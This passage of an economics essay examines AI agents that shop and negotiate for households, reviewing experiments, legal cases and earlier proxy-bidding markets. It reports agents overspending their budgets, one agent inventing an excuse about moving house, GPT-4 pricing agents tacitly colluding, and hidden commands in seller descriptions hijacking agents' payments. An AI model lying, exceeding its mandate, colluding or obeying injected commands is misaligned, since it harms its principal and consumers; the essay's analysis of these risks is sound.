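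Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The ratings fit that conclusion, but the rankings are too few to settle it. Chance alone would split 28 people at least as unevenly as 17 to 11 about a third of the time, and a real preference for the better model's results could easily go undetected in a group this small. Still, the participants could see the results of all four markets when they answered. An ordinary customer sees only the deal her own agent made and would find a gap of $2 or $3 much harder to spot.

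The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they traded with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want a reputation as a haggler. Strangers, and companies with something to gain, would probably bargain harder. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents trade well and that the more expensive one trades better. It has released stronger models since, so the gap between its best and cheapest agents may have changed.

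### What a weaker agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of disadvantage in simulated negotiations over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They haggled for up to 30 rounds.

When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the better negotiators among the nine models tested, the average price was about $1.42 million, because home prices dominate the average. Buyers using the much weaker GPT-3.5 paid DeepSeek-R1 sellers about 2% more, or nearly $30,000. Sellers using GPT-3.5 got 14% less from DeepSeek-R1 buyers. The seller's model generally mattered more than the buyer's, which suggests that a household would lose more by using a poor agent to sell its car than by using one to buy the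 next.

Most of these losses are somebody else's gain. If Ana pays Ben $3 too much for a lamp because her agent is worse than his, Ben gains the $3. If their agents were equally poor, neither would have an edge. But when a deal doesn't happen, everyone who would have gained from it loses out, and in Project Deal the people with Haiku completed about two fewer deals each. Giving every household a basic agent, as Krier suggests, could therefore bring more people into the market without putting them on equal terms.

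Some mistakes in Zhu and colleagues' negotiations had little to do with the opponent's strength. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked. The seller then quoted a price near the budget, sometimes above the retail price, and the agent accepted. Others kept asking for a discount long after the seller had named its lowest price. Agents with generous budgets also bargained less, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the loosest budgets than with the tightest. A person who sets a high limit to be safe may therefore pay more, even if the agent never reaches the limit. All nine models are now old, so these results are a poor guide to how much current agents lose, but a principal still has good reason to tell her agent less about her finances than it asks for.

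### Habits the principal never asked for

Someone who says only that she wants a good stapler leaves the rest of the choice to the agent's own tendencies. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured these tendencies in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels at random to see how much each affected the agent's choice.

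A product's position had a large effect on whether a model picked it. GPT-4.1 would pick the top left of eight identical products an estimated 37% of the time and the bottom right about 4%, when chance would give each 12.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 picked more often from the middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the right. Telling a model to ignore position barely helped, and strong position effects remained when the model received a plain list of data instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. A person whose agent runs on such a model could start getting different products even though her own preferences hadn't changed.

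The models usually noticed which of several otherwise identical products was the better buy. But when one product was rated just 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agents. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI system do this, the products' market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model, though the gain was significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

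*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that in a simulated market with agents on both sides, all the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received. This made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Sellers in such a market would gain more by spending on faster servers than on better products.

The models in the shopping experiment chose for "a typical person", so the results show what they do without instructions. A principal who specifies a colour, brand or budget is safer, because the newest of the models made almost no mistakes on those. All the models tested are at least a year old. Visa's benchmark suggests that agents still make mistakes, but it didn't test for these biases.

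### Who else the agent works for

The agent provider, the company that builds or runs the agent, can also introduce a bias on purpose. It may take a commission from some sellers, charge for sponsored placement or have goods of its own to sell.

Suppose Ines needs a kettle. One costs $40 and is worth $60 to her. Another costs $45 and is worth $55, and its maker pays her agent's provider a 10% commission. If the agent steers her to the second kettle, the provider earns $4.50 and her surplus, the gain she makes from the trade, falls from $20 to $10. The second kettle works, so she has no reason to suspect anything. An approval mandate doesn't protect her if the agent shows her only the second kettle.

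In two experiments with 2,012 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues randomly chose which products to mark as sponsored. Conversational agents steered people to these products at nearly three times the rate of a traditional search, and few people noticed, according to The Commonplace (2026), a newsletter. Because the choice was random, product quality can't explain the difference.

In Allouah and colleagues' shop, agents were less likely to choose products labeled "sponsored", so an agent can resist a shop's advertising. It is much less likely to resist its own provider, which writes its instructions. An auditor could test an agent's loyalty to its user by giving it the same shopping requests many times and changing only which seller pays the provider a commission. A loyal agent's choices would stay the same. Nobody can run this test on a human broker, because the broker would remember the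 earlier requests.

The law has long required human agents to be loyal. In common-law countries, an estate agent who secretly takes money from the buyer generally has to hand it over to the seller who hired him. Software can't owe such a duty, so the duty would have to fall on the provider, and it isn't settled whether a company that runs someone's shopping agent is legally that person's agent. Ordinary bans on deceiving consumers still apply, so Anthropic slightly overstates the gap when it writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

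Some disclosure rules also come close. Since 2022, European Union law has prohibited search results that hide that a seller paid for a higher ranking. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. Lawmakers wrote both rules for lists of results, and there is little to label when an agent buys one kettle without showing a list. In the United States, the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a general duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's data. The Data Care Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2018, would have created a narrower duty, but Congress did not pass it.

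Britain went further than disclosure with financial advisers. Since the end of 2012, it has banned them from taking commissions from the companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary savers, so clients pay for the advice themselves. A similar rule for trading agents would remove the provider's reason to recommend the worse kettle, but Ines would then have to pay for the agent. When Anthropic asked the participants in Project Deal whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes, though the participants were well paid and had just enjoyed using one. Without a ban, people who can afford a subscription may get agents that work only for them, while everyone else uses free agents that sellers pay for. Poorer households could then have agents that are both less loyal and worse at negotiating.

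### Staying within the mandate

Even a loyal agent that knows what its principal wants may do something she hasn't authorized. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, buyers' agents had instructions to reject any price above their budget. The smallest of the nine models, Qwen2.5-7B, broke this rule in about 12% of cases, GPT-3.5 in about 6%, and most of the others in less than 3%. The researchers had set some budgets below the seller's cost to see whether the agents would walk away, and no agent overspent when its budget covered the retail price.

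A capped payment token would have blocked the overspending, but it can't prevent other kinds of overstepping. While two agents in Project Deal were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one agent apologized for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Nobody had told it to write that. The lie was harmless, but an agent that made up an excuse or a competing offer while selling a house could expose its principal to a lawsuit.

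More capable models aren't necessarily better at following their instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it went over budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Both rates are low, and GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, went over budget more often than either. Still, a buyer can't assume that the agent that gets her the best price will also stay within her budget. She is safer with limits the agent can't change, such as a spending cap on her card or a rule that the seller can't ship until she confirms.

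## Whether trading agents keep an economy decentralized

A spending cap protects a household from its own agent but doesn't limit the combined effect of ten million agents. Every household could keep its money and its right to shop elsewhere while software from a few companies made most of the choices.

An economy can be decentralized in three ways. Ownership is decentralized when many people hold the goods and the money. Decision-making is decentralized when many people decide what to buy, from whom and on what terms. Software is decentralized when the programs that search and compare come from many independent developers. In an ordinary market nobody needs to separate these, because the person who owns the money also decides how to spend it, mostly without software.

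| | Who owns the money and goods? | Who decides? | How many programs do the choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households shop for themselves | Many people | Many people | None |
| Agents on three models, with bounded mandates | Many people | Many people, except on details they left open | Three |
| Agents on three models, with open mandates | Many people | Mostly the three models | Three |
| One computer clears the households' own bids | Many people | Many people | One |
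| A planning authority assigns goods | The authority | The authority | One is enough |

Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each participant's percentage share and adding the results. If ten million households have equal budgets, their total is 0.001. If half of them trade through one AI model, 30% through a second and 20% through a third, the total for the models is 3,800. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Counting brands of agent could understate concentration, since several brands may run on the same company's model.

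The concentration matters less when a household tells its agent which kettle to buy and at what price, because the household has then made the decision itself, whichever model carries it out. If the mandate is open, much of the choice depends on the model's tendencies, which a provider can change for all its users overnight. For example, Google's update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed which row of a shop's page the model tended to choose from. Even so, a provider is not a planning authority, because it cannot take a household's money or stop the household from shopping without an agent.

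### When everyone sends an agent

On a website for finding contractors, an agent that writes to fifty plumbers helps the customer who sent it. Strange Loop Canon simulated what happens when every customer has such an agent. In the simulation, a match forms only if it is good enough for both sides. The customers' agents send requests to the contractors' agents, which need computing time to answer them.

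At full adoption, contractors received five times as many requests, and the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%. Net welfare, the value of the matches minus the cost of searching, fell by 88%. Each agent gained by sending one more request, and almost all the harm from the longer queue fell on others.

Crowding explains only part of this fall. If 100 requests originally drew 48 answers, contractors working at the same pace would answer 48 of the 500 they now receive, or almost 10%, but at 2% they answer only ten. The collapse therefore depends on how the simulation makes overloaded contractors behave, and real contractors might buy more computing power or block the worst offenders.

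Adding money and an exchange recovered most of the lost welfare. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 contractors, a million pairs might need to talk, but only 2,000 parties need to see a posted price. Charging for each request would also shorten the queue, because if a request cost 50 cents, an agent would write only to contractors from whom it expected at least 50 cents of benefit. The essay is an unreviewed blog post about invented customers, so its 88% figure is not a forecast. The underlying problem of too many messages is more believable because it already exists in email.

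### Clearer wants favour a central computer

The same simulation compared search, in which customers write to contractors one after another until a match holds, with central clearing, in which the platform computes the matches. Central clearing needs far fewer messages, but it requires information about what people want. Search has the advantage when people find their wants hard to describe, since a customer can discover in conversation that a carpenter understands old staircases.

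Suppose Omar has an old staircase to repair. By writing to ten carpenters, he would find one whose work is worth $200 more to him than it costs, but he would spend $60 worth of his time, leaving a gain of $140. A platform that knows only which boxes he ticked on a form would find him a carpenter for a gain of $120, so he does better by searching himself. If the platform can use a language model to read his paragraph about the staircase and find him a carpenter for a gain of $180, he does better by letting it choose. Better preference elicitation therefore favours central clearing.

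An agent also makes searching cheaper, which favors decentralized trade. If Omar's agent can write to the ten carpenters for pennies, search is worth almost $200 to him, which again makes it better than the platform. This advantage lasts only while few other people have such agents. Once everyone does, the carpenters stop answering, and central clearing or a price for attention becomes attractive to all of them.

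Central clearing doesn't require central ownership. For example, a computer matches newly qualified American doctors to separately owned hospitals. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, knowledge that headquarters can collect favours central ownership of the cafés, but in the contractors' market it favours only a central computation. Even so, the company that runs the computation learns what everybody wants, writes the matching rule and can charge both sides for using it.

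### Agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace*, by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, gives more detailed evidence that agents depend on whoever runs the search. In its larger version, agents for 100 invented customers dealt with agents for 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Their agent had to find restaurants, ask about prices and amenities, and pay for an order.

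A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. For example, a customer who wanted live music and paid the average price of $20 for dinner would end up $20 ahead if the restaurant had it and $20 behind if it didn't.

Agents did best when the search system gave them the three best-matching businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the largest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through results, although the commercial models still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest suitable menu without asking about amenities.

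Agents made worse purchases when they saw more search results. When the researchers raised the number of results from three to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they saw. The drop in gains counts against the agents' supposed great advantage, which is the ability to consider far more options than a person can.

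One likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, the model that did this least, accepted the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third one's 13%. This 4.5-fold advantage for speed is well below the 10- to 30-fold advantage that the paper's abstract gives for all models. Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but an agent with 100 results is more likely to write to unsuitable businesses and then accept whichever replies first.

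If agents shop well only after a search system has narrowed 300 businesses to three, the operator of that system has made most of the decision. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may consider more options before choosing.

Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem with speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how trading firms spend heavily to react microseconds before their rivals. One remedy is a batch auction, which collects orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price. Arriving slightly earlier then gives no advantage, but no new price can form between auctions. After Taiwan's exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies.

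A day's delay matters much less to a customer choosing a builder than to a stock trader. The customer's agent could also hold all offers until Friday and then compare them, without any central auction.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers use software too, and software that responds quickly to price cuts can keep prices up. For example, two shops might sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $20. A hundred customers a week buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and nobody will pay more than $40. At $40, each shop earns $1,000 a week. If one cuts its price to $39, it takes all the customers and earns $1,900 that week. But if the other then drops to $22 and the first has to match it, both earn $100 a week from then on. After two weeks, the first shop has earned the same $2,000 it would have earned at $40, and after that it earns $900 a week less.

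A shop that foresees this keeps its price at $40, and the owners never need to speak to each other. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is easier to sustain when software checks the rival's price every few minutes, because then the first week's extra profit disappears too.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would collude by having GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own results, and was told to maximize long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Innocent-looking changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went. In their written plans, the agents often mentioned avoiding price wars.

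GPT-4 is now an old model, and simulated shoppers cannot complain or start a rival shop. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found something similar among real petrol stations in Germany. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had apparently adopted pricing software, but not after only one had. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

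Customers' agents could weaken tacit collusion. They notice every price cut, which makes undercutting more rewarding, and they can bargain for private discounts. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that secret discounts undermine cartels, because members cannot punish a price cut they don't see. A shop could try to detect these discounts by having its own agent pose as a customer and ask a rival for a quote.

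Competition law has trouble with such cases because it mainly prohibits agreements, and two programs that separately learn to avoid a price war have not obviously agreed to anything. Since January 2026, California has prohibited businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. This helps against competitors who knowingly let one program set prices for all of them, but it does less about shops whose separate agents have learned not to undercut each other.

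### One mistake, copied a million times

Prices can also go wrong when nobody is trying to raise them. Hadfield and Koh's condition for agents to leave prices undisturbed was that their errors be independent and average out to zero. If each of N agents typically misjudges its principal's value for a mattress by σ dollars, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in their average is

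σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If a million agents each make a typical error of $10 and their errors are independent, the average is off by about one cent. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, the average is off by about $5, and adding another million households makes almost no difference. Mattress makers would then get false information about what people want.

Having households use models from different companies would do less to keep an economy decentralized than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Answering test questions is different from making purchases, but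 models that misread the same question may also misread the same product description.

Laboratory markets are more encouraging. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment in which traders who bid at random, constrained only to avoid losses, did almost as well as people in a double auction. This suggests that good market rules can make up for much of what traders lack in intelligence. But the random traders made their mistakes independently, whereas copies of one model might all sell at the same time. In the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, high-frequency trading programs made the fall worse, though they did not start it.

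### Walled gardens and an open web

An agent is useful only if businesses will deal with it. In an open web of agents, any agent could contact any other, with a person's agent working like a browser and a business's agent like a website. In a closed system, a platform gives people free agents that can deal only with businesses the platform has admitted. In March 2025, Meta offered businesses on Facebook and Instagram free customer-service agents that only people on Meta's own platforms could reach.

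Closed platforms have advantages because their operators can screen out fraudulent businesses, settle disputes and insure customers against an agent's mistakes. In *Magentic Marketplace*, some businesses falsely claimed Michelin recognition or hid commands to customers' agents in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks, but hidden commands could redirect all the payments made by GPT-4o and by two smaller models that anyone can download. A platform that removed such descriptions would protect its users.

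It could also charge businesses for admission and sell them higher places in the ranking. The same could happen on an open web. Agents would need some way to find honest plumbers among millions of listings, and if most agents came to rely on one directory, its owner could sell places too.

Open systems also need common standards. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, developed with more than 60 organizations including Mastercard and PayPal, lets an agent carry a cryptographically signed record of what its user has authorized. Aldridge observes that the new protocols deal with tools, payment and identity, but none determines who gets a scarce resource. A shop can also refuse to serve an agent even if it can read that record.

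### May a shop turn away a customer's agent?

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, American courts have begun to decide whether a platform can shut out its customers' agents. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, joined Mozilla and others in urging the appeals court to reverse the order.

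The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the court based its decision on how the assistant works. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant takes pictures of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Since Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court held that the user "accesses" Amazon and the assistant is merely a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

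The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court declined to set general rules for AI agents or to decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind the customer, so a decision that protects the agent's provider may not protect the customer. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people would have to check the terms of every site they visit, but accepts that websites need some power to block hostile software.

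Amazon relied on its terms when it blocked Meta's Muse in September. A notice told shoppers that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had accepted. Amazon's robots.txt, the file in which websites list the programs they want to keep out, was no use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* explains that the file lists 99 programs but Muse has no name to list, and that compliance is voluntary anyway. Meta had announced that Muse's browsing would look like the user's own.

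*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) sets out Amazon's case for blocking Muse. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon further complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages, which some customers would consider an advantage.

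In the latest ruling, a federal judge narrowed Amazon's amended lawsuit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The appeals court's reasoning suggests that if an assistant visited Amazon from its provider's servers instead of the customer's device, the provider would look much more like the visitor. That gives providers a reason to run agents on people's own machines.

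So far, anti-hacking law gives American shops little help against an agent that works through the customer's own browser. A shop can still block the agent if it detects it, and may be able to enforce its terms against the customer. The security complaints deserve an answer, and requiring agents to identify themselves would partly address them, but it would also make agents easier to exclude. Amazon has its own shopping agent, and if every large shop admits only its own, no agent will be able to compare prices across shops.

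### What keeps the providers in check

Customers can discipline a provider by leaving if switching is easy. Moving a payment card takes minutes, but a new agent has to learn the customer's preferences. A written description of those preferences may help. In the experiments on preference elicitation, agents did fairly well with such descriptions, even when an AI system had written them, so a household could ask its old agent to write one for the new agent. This would work less well for choices that depend on very many traits, such as finding a flatmate.

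European law already gives people part of this. The General Data Protection Regulation lets them take data they have provided to one company to another. Regulators read this to include records of their activity, such as orders, but not what the company inferred from them. Ines could take her list of kettles to another provider, but not the old agent's conclusion that she dislikes plastic. The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users a free and continuous way to pass on the data they generate.

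Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let people use trading agents without a provider. In the restaurant version of *Magentic Marketplace*, the small open model GPT-OSS-20b made better purchases than the commercial GPT-4o, though its results dropped noticeably when it had to search for itself. It was also among the easiest to manipulate. A household that runs its own agent is safe from a provider that takes commissions, but it must find its own protection against dishonest sellers. Open models also don't by themselves make agents' errors independent, because households that download the same model share its faults.

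Competition law could keep the market open where switching does not. American law generally lets even a very large company choose whom to deal with, so a court is unlikely to order Amazon to admit every agent just because customers would benefit. Authorities have a stronger case when a company restricts what others may do. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of punishing sellers who offered lower prices on other sites, which Amazon denies. If the accusation is true, an agent that compares every shop will often find the same price in all of them.

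## Earlier systems in which people bid through a proxy

Nobody has yet observed an economy of trading agents over several years, but simpler systems have a longer record. An American food charity, a business school and a government laboratory each gave people a budget and let them compete for scarce goods. Help with the bidding ranged from an employee who could stand in for a busy director to a thermostat that bid every five minutes.

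### Food banks that preferred to bid for themselves

Feeding America passes on donated food to about 210 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Until 2005 it assigned this food through a queue. A food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received compared with the need in its area, measured mainly by the number of poor people. When a food bank reached the front, Feeding America offered it a truckload, and it had four to six hours to accept. If the food bank refused, it still lost its place. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes this system and its replacement, which Prendergast helped to design.

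Under the queue, a food bank with 1% more need received about 1% more food, as Feeding America wanted. But the queue treated all pounds of food alike. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks handed out and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when the warehouse there was already full of them. This was Hayek's knowledge problem on a small scale, since headquarters didn't know what the food bank directors knew about their own stock.

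Under the new Choice System, food banks bid for about 50 truckloads every weekday. They pay in shares, an artificial currency that they can spend only on this food. Real money would have favoured food banks with rich donors nearby, so Feeding America gives out shares according to need. Every midnight it redistributes the shares that food banks spent that day. If they spent 10,000, a food bank with 2% of the total need receives 200.

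Directors enter sealed bids in two auctions a day, and the winner pays what it bid. Prendergast wanted winners to pay only the second-highest bid, to encourage honest bidding, but the design committee thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer. Directors therefore use past prices to judge how low they can bid and still win. They can also bid a negative number for an unpopular load, and if they win, they receive shares for taking it.

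Many directors disliked the idea of a market. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in western Michigan and sat on the committee, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Most of the committee's objections were practical. Its members feared that large food banks with dozens of workers would outbid small ones with a handful. They spent more than a year on the design and added several protections. Sealed bids stop anyone from winning by watching the screen until the last second. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest, and several food banks can bid together and split a truckload. A food bank could also describe its needs in broad terms to a Feeding America employee, who would bid on its behalf.

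Hardly any food bank directors accepted Feeding America's offer to have an employee bid for them, and those who did used it only for short holidays. Directors did use the other protections, including credit, which was involved in about 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011. The low use of bidding by employees suggests that people won't always delegate when they can, though a director has more reason to bid in person than most shoppers do. Each truckload holds at least 25,000 pounds of food, and an employee working from a broad description of needs wouldn't know that the food bank's refrigerators had filled up that morning.

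The bids showed food banks' preferences, which the queue had hidden. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had more produce than they could use. Food banks with good local donors bought smaller amounts of expensive food or left shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Those that concentrated on cheap food got 66% more of it than they would have under an equal split, and 10% more of the expensive kinds. Arnold became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

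Supply grew too. Feeding America had distributed 200 to 220 million pounds a year through the queue, and the total rose by more than 50 million in the first year of bidding. About 12 million pounds a year came from food banks selling one another their own surplus for shares. It is harder to say how much of the remaining growth the auctions caused, because no comparable network kept its queue. Directors did the bidding, not the people who eat the food, so the figures also reflect what directors wanted for their clients, which may differ from what the clients would have chosen.

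### Course schedules from computed prices

At the Wharton School in Philadelphia, about 1,700 business students compete each semester for seats in up to 350 courses. They used to bid for seats themselves with artificial money, so they had to guess what each seat would cost. A student who guessed badly could finish with plenty of money and no courses. In autumn 2013, Wharton replaced the auction with software that does the bidding. Its designers, Budish, Cachon and colleagues, explain how it works in *Course Match* (2017).

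Each student gives every course a number from 0 to 100. She can also add or subtract up to 200 for a pair of courses if she wants to take them together or wants only one of them. The software shows her which schedules rank highest under her numbers, so she can correct them before the deadline. After the deadline, it looks for prices at which every student can have the best schedule she can afford without overfilling any course. A student has no reason to misstate her wants, because the software uses her numbers only to choose her own schedule, and one student among 1,700 can hardly move a price.

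Students in the same year have almost equal budgets. If the budgets were exactly equal, there might be no prices at which the number of buyers matches the number of seats. For example, Priya and Tom are competing for one seat in Entrepreneurship and one in Venture Capital. Both want both courses, and both prefer Entrepreneurship if they can have only one. If each has 100 tokens, they will both buy Entrepreneurship at any price up to 100, and neither can buy it at a higher price. But if Priya has 101 tokens, the software can charge 101 for Entrepreneurship and 100 for Venture Capital, so Priya gets Entrepreneurship and Tom gets Venture Capital.

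Tom would rather have Priya's course. According to the theory behind Course Match, if one student prefers another's schedule, taking one course out of that schedule would end the envy. This holds only between students with nearly the same budget. Wharton gave second-year students 5,000 tokens each plus a random extra of at most 80, and gave first-year students less.

Even with slightly unequal budgets, there aren't always prices that work. Suppose Priya now wants both courses or neither, while Tom wants just one and would accept either.

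- If the two prices add up to 101 or less, Priya buys both. At least one of them then costs no more than 50.5, so Tom buys a seat that she has already taken.
- If the prices add up to more than 101, Priya buys neither. Tom buys at most one, so at least one seat with a price on it stays empty.

No prices fill both seats exactly, which is why economists call the result an approximate equilibrium. The theory does limit the error. If M is the number of courses and k is the most courses any student takes, there are prices at which the squared errors, counted in seats, add up to no more than

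kM/2.

With 351 courses and students taking up to eight, the limit is 1,404, which is reached if every course is two seats off. A school can't put 52 students in a room for 50, so the software raises the prices of overfull courses until everyone fits. It then lets students spend up to 10% more than their budgets on the remaining seats. In spring 2014, the empty seats that still had a price made up only 0.07% of the value of all seats.

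Students liked the change. Wharton asked them to rate the system from 1 to 7, and the table shows the share who answered 6 or 7.

| | Auction, 2013 | Course Match, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The registration system is effective | 24% | 53% |
| I was satisfied with my schedule | 45% | 64% |
| The system allocates classes fairly | 28% | 65% |

The first row somewhat overstates the gain from Course Match, because 43% had called the auction effective in 2010 and 2011, before its rating fell. Popular courses also went to more students under Course Match. In the last autumn of the auction, 32% of second-year students got no seat in any of the 20 most expensive courses, compared with 13% a year later. The designers evaluated the system themselves, and some of them could receive royalties if anyone sells the software, but the improvement in perceived fairness is large.

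It is less clear how accurately students reported their wants. Every course starts at 0, which means "not wanted", so a student who overlooks a course has in effect rejected it. She also can't say that she wants three courses only as a set. Budish and Judd Kessler tested the reporting system in laboratory experiments before Wharton adopted it, and Budish (2015) credits that work with helping to put the theory into practice. But Budish and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how well the system captured Wharton students' preferences. They reason that satisfaction would have been low if students had reported badly. This argument is only partly convincing, because a student can be pleased with her schedule without knowing that a better one was within her budget. The people in Anthropic's office market were similarly content with deals that a stronger agent would have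 improved.

Students who discover a mistake can drop and add courses shortly before term, first come, first served. Several business schools have since replaced course bidding with the same method, according to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024).

### Thermostats that bid every five minutes

The power lines serving the Olympic Peninsula in Washington state were close to their limit in very cold weather. From early 2006 to March 2007, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested whether household devices could relieve such lines by responding to prices. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes the trial, which included 112 homes. About 30 homes paid a price that changed every five minutes, and their thermostats bid for electricity. The others had a fixed price, a price that varied by time of day, or no experimental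 price.

A resident chose a temperature and picked a comfort setting from a list. Kiesling (2008), an economist who helped to design the trial, describes this as deciding how much comfort to trade for savings. Behind each setting were a temperature limit and a number, k, that controlled how strongly the thermostat bid. For air conditioning, the bid was

P + kσ × (T − T₀) / (T₁ − T₀),

where P is the average price over the past 24 hours, σ is the standard deviation of that price, T is the room's temperature, T₀ is the temperature the resident wants and T₁ is the highest the setting allows.

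Suppose electricity has averaged 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour with a standard deviation of 2.5 cents. The resident wants 72°F, and her setting allows up to 76°F with a k of 2, meaning that the thermostat bids two standard deviations above the average price at that limit. When the room reaches 74°F, halfway to the limit, the thermostat bids 10 cents. If the market price is 9 cents, the air conditioner runs. If it is 12 cents, the thermostat lets the room warm to 75.6°F before cooling it. A setting that favours comfort has a higher k, so the thermostat outbids others sooner, while an economical setting lets the temperature drift further. Heating works the same way in reverse.

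A central computer ranked the bids from highest to lowest and the offers of power from lowest to highest, and set the price where the two met. Power for lights and refrigerators couldn't be delayed, so the system entered bids for them high enough to win every time. Water heaters didn't bid because they had no way to report their temperature. They switched off at random, more often the further the price rose above its average.

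The trial treated all the devices as if they shared one power line and limited how much that line could carry. Demand exceeded supply in only one of more than 100,000 five-minute intervals. Peak demand fell by about 5% when the limit was 750 kilowatts and by about 20% when it was 500. Water pumps and diesel generators also took part, so the households weren't solely responsible for keeping the line within its limit.

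It is difficult to infer from the payments households received how much they would have saved on a real bill. Their ordinary bills stayed the same. The project put cash into an account for each home every month, subtracted the cost of the home's electricity at the experimental price, and posted a cheque for the remainder every quarter, so residents could gain money but not lose any. The project had also promised an average of $150 and adjusted the payments to come close to it. Lower costs don't necessarily mean that households used less electricity. During the period with the tighter limit, homes with five-minute prices used 14.2 kilowatt-hours a day for heating and cooling, compared with a baseline of 12.2, but used more of it in the early morning, when electricity was cheapest.

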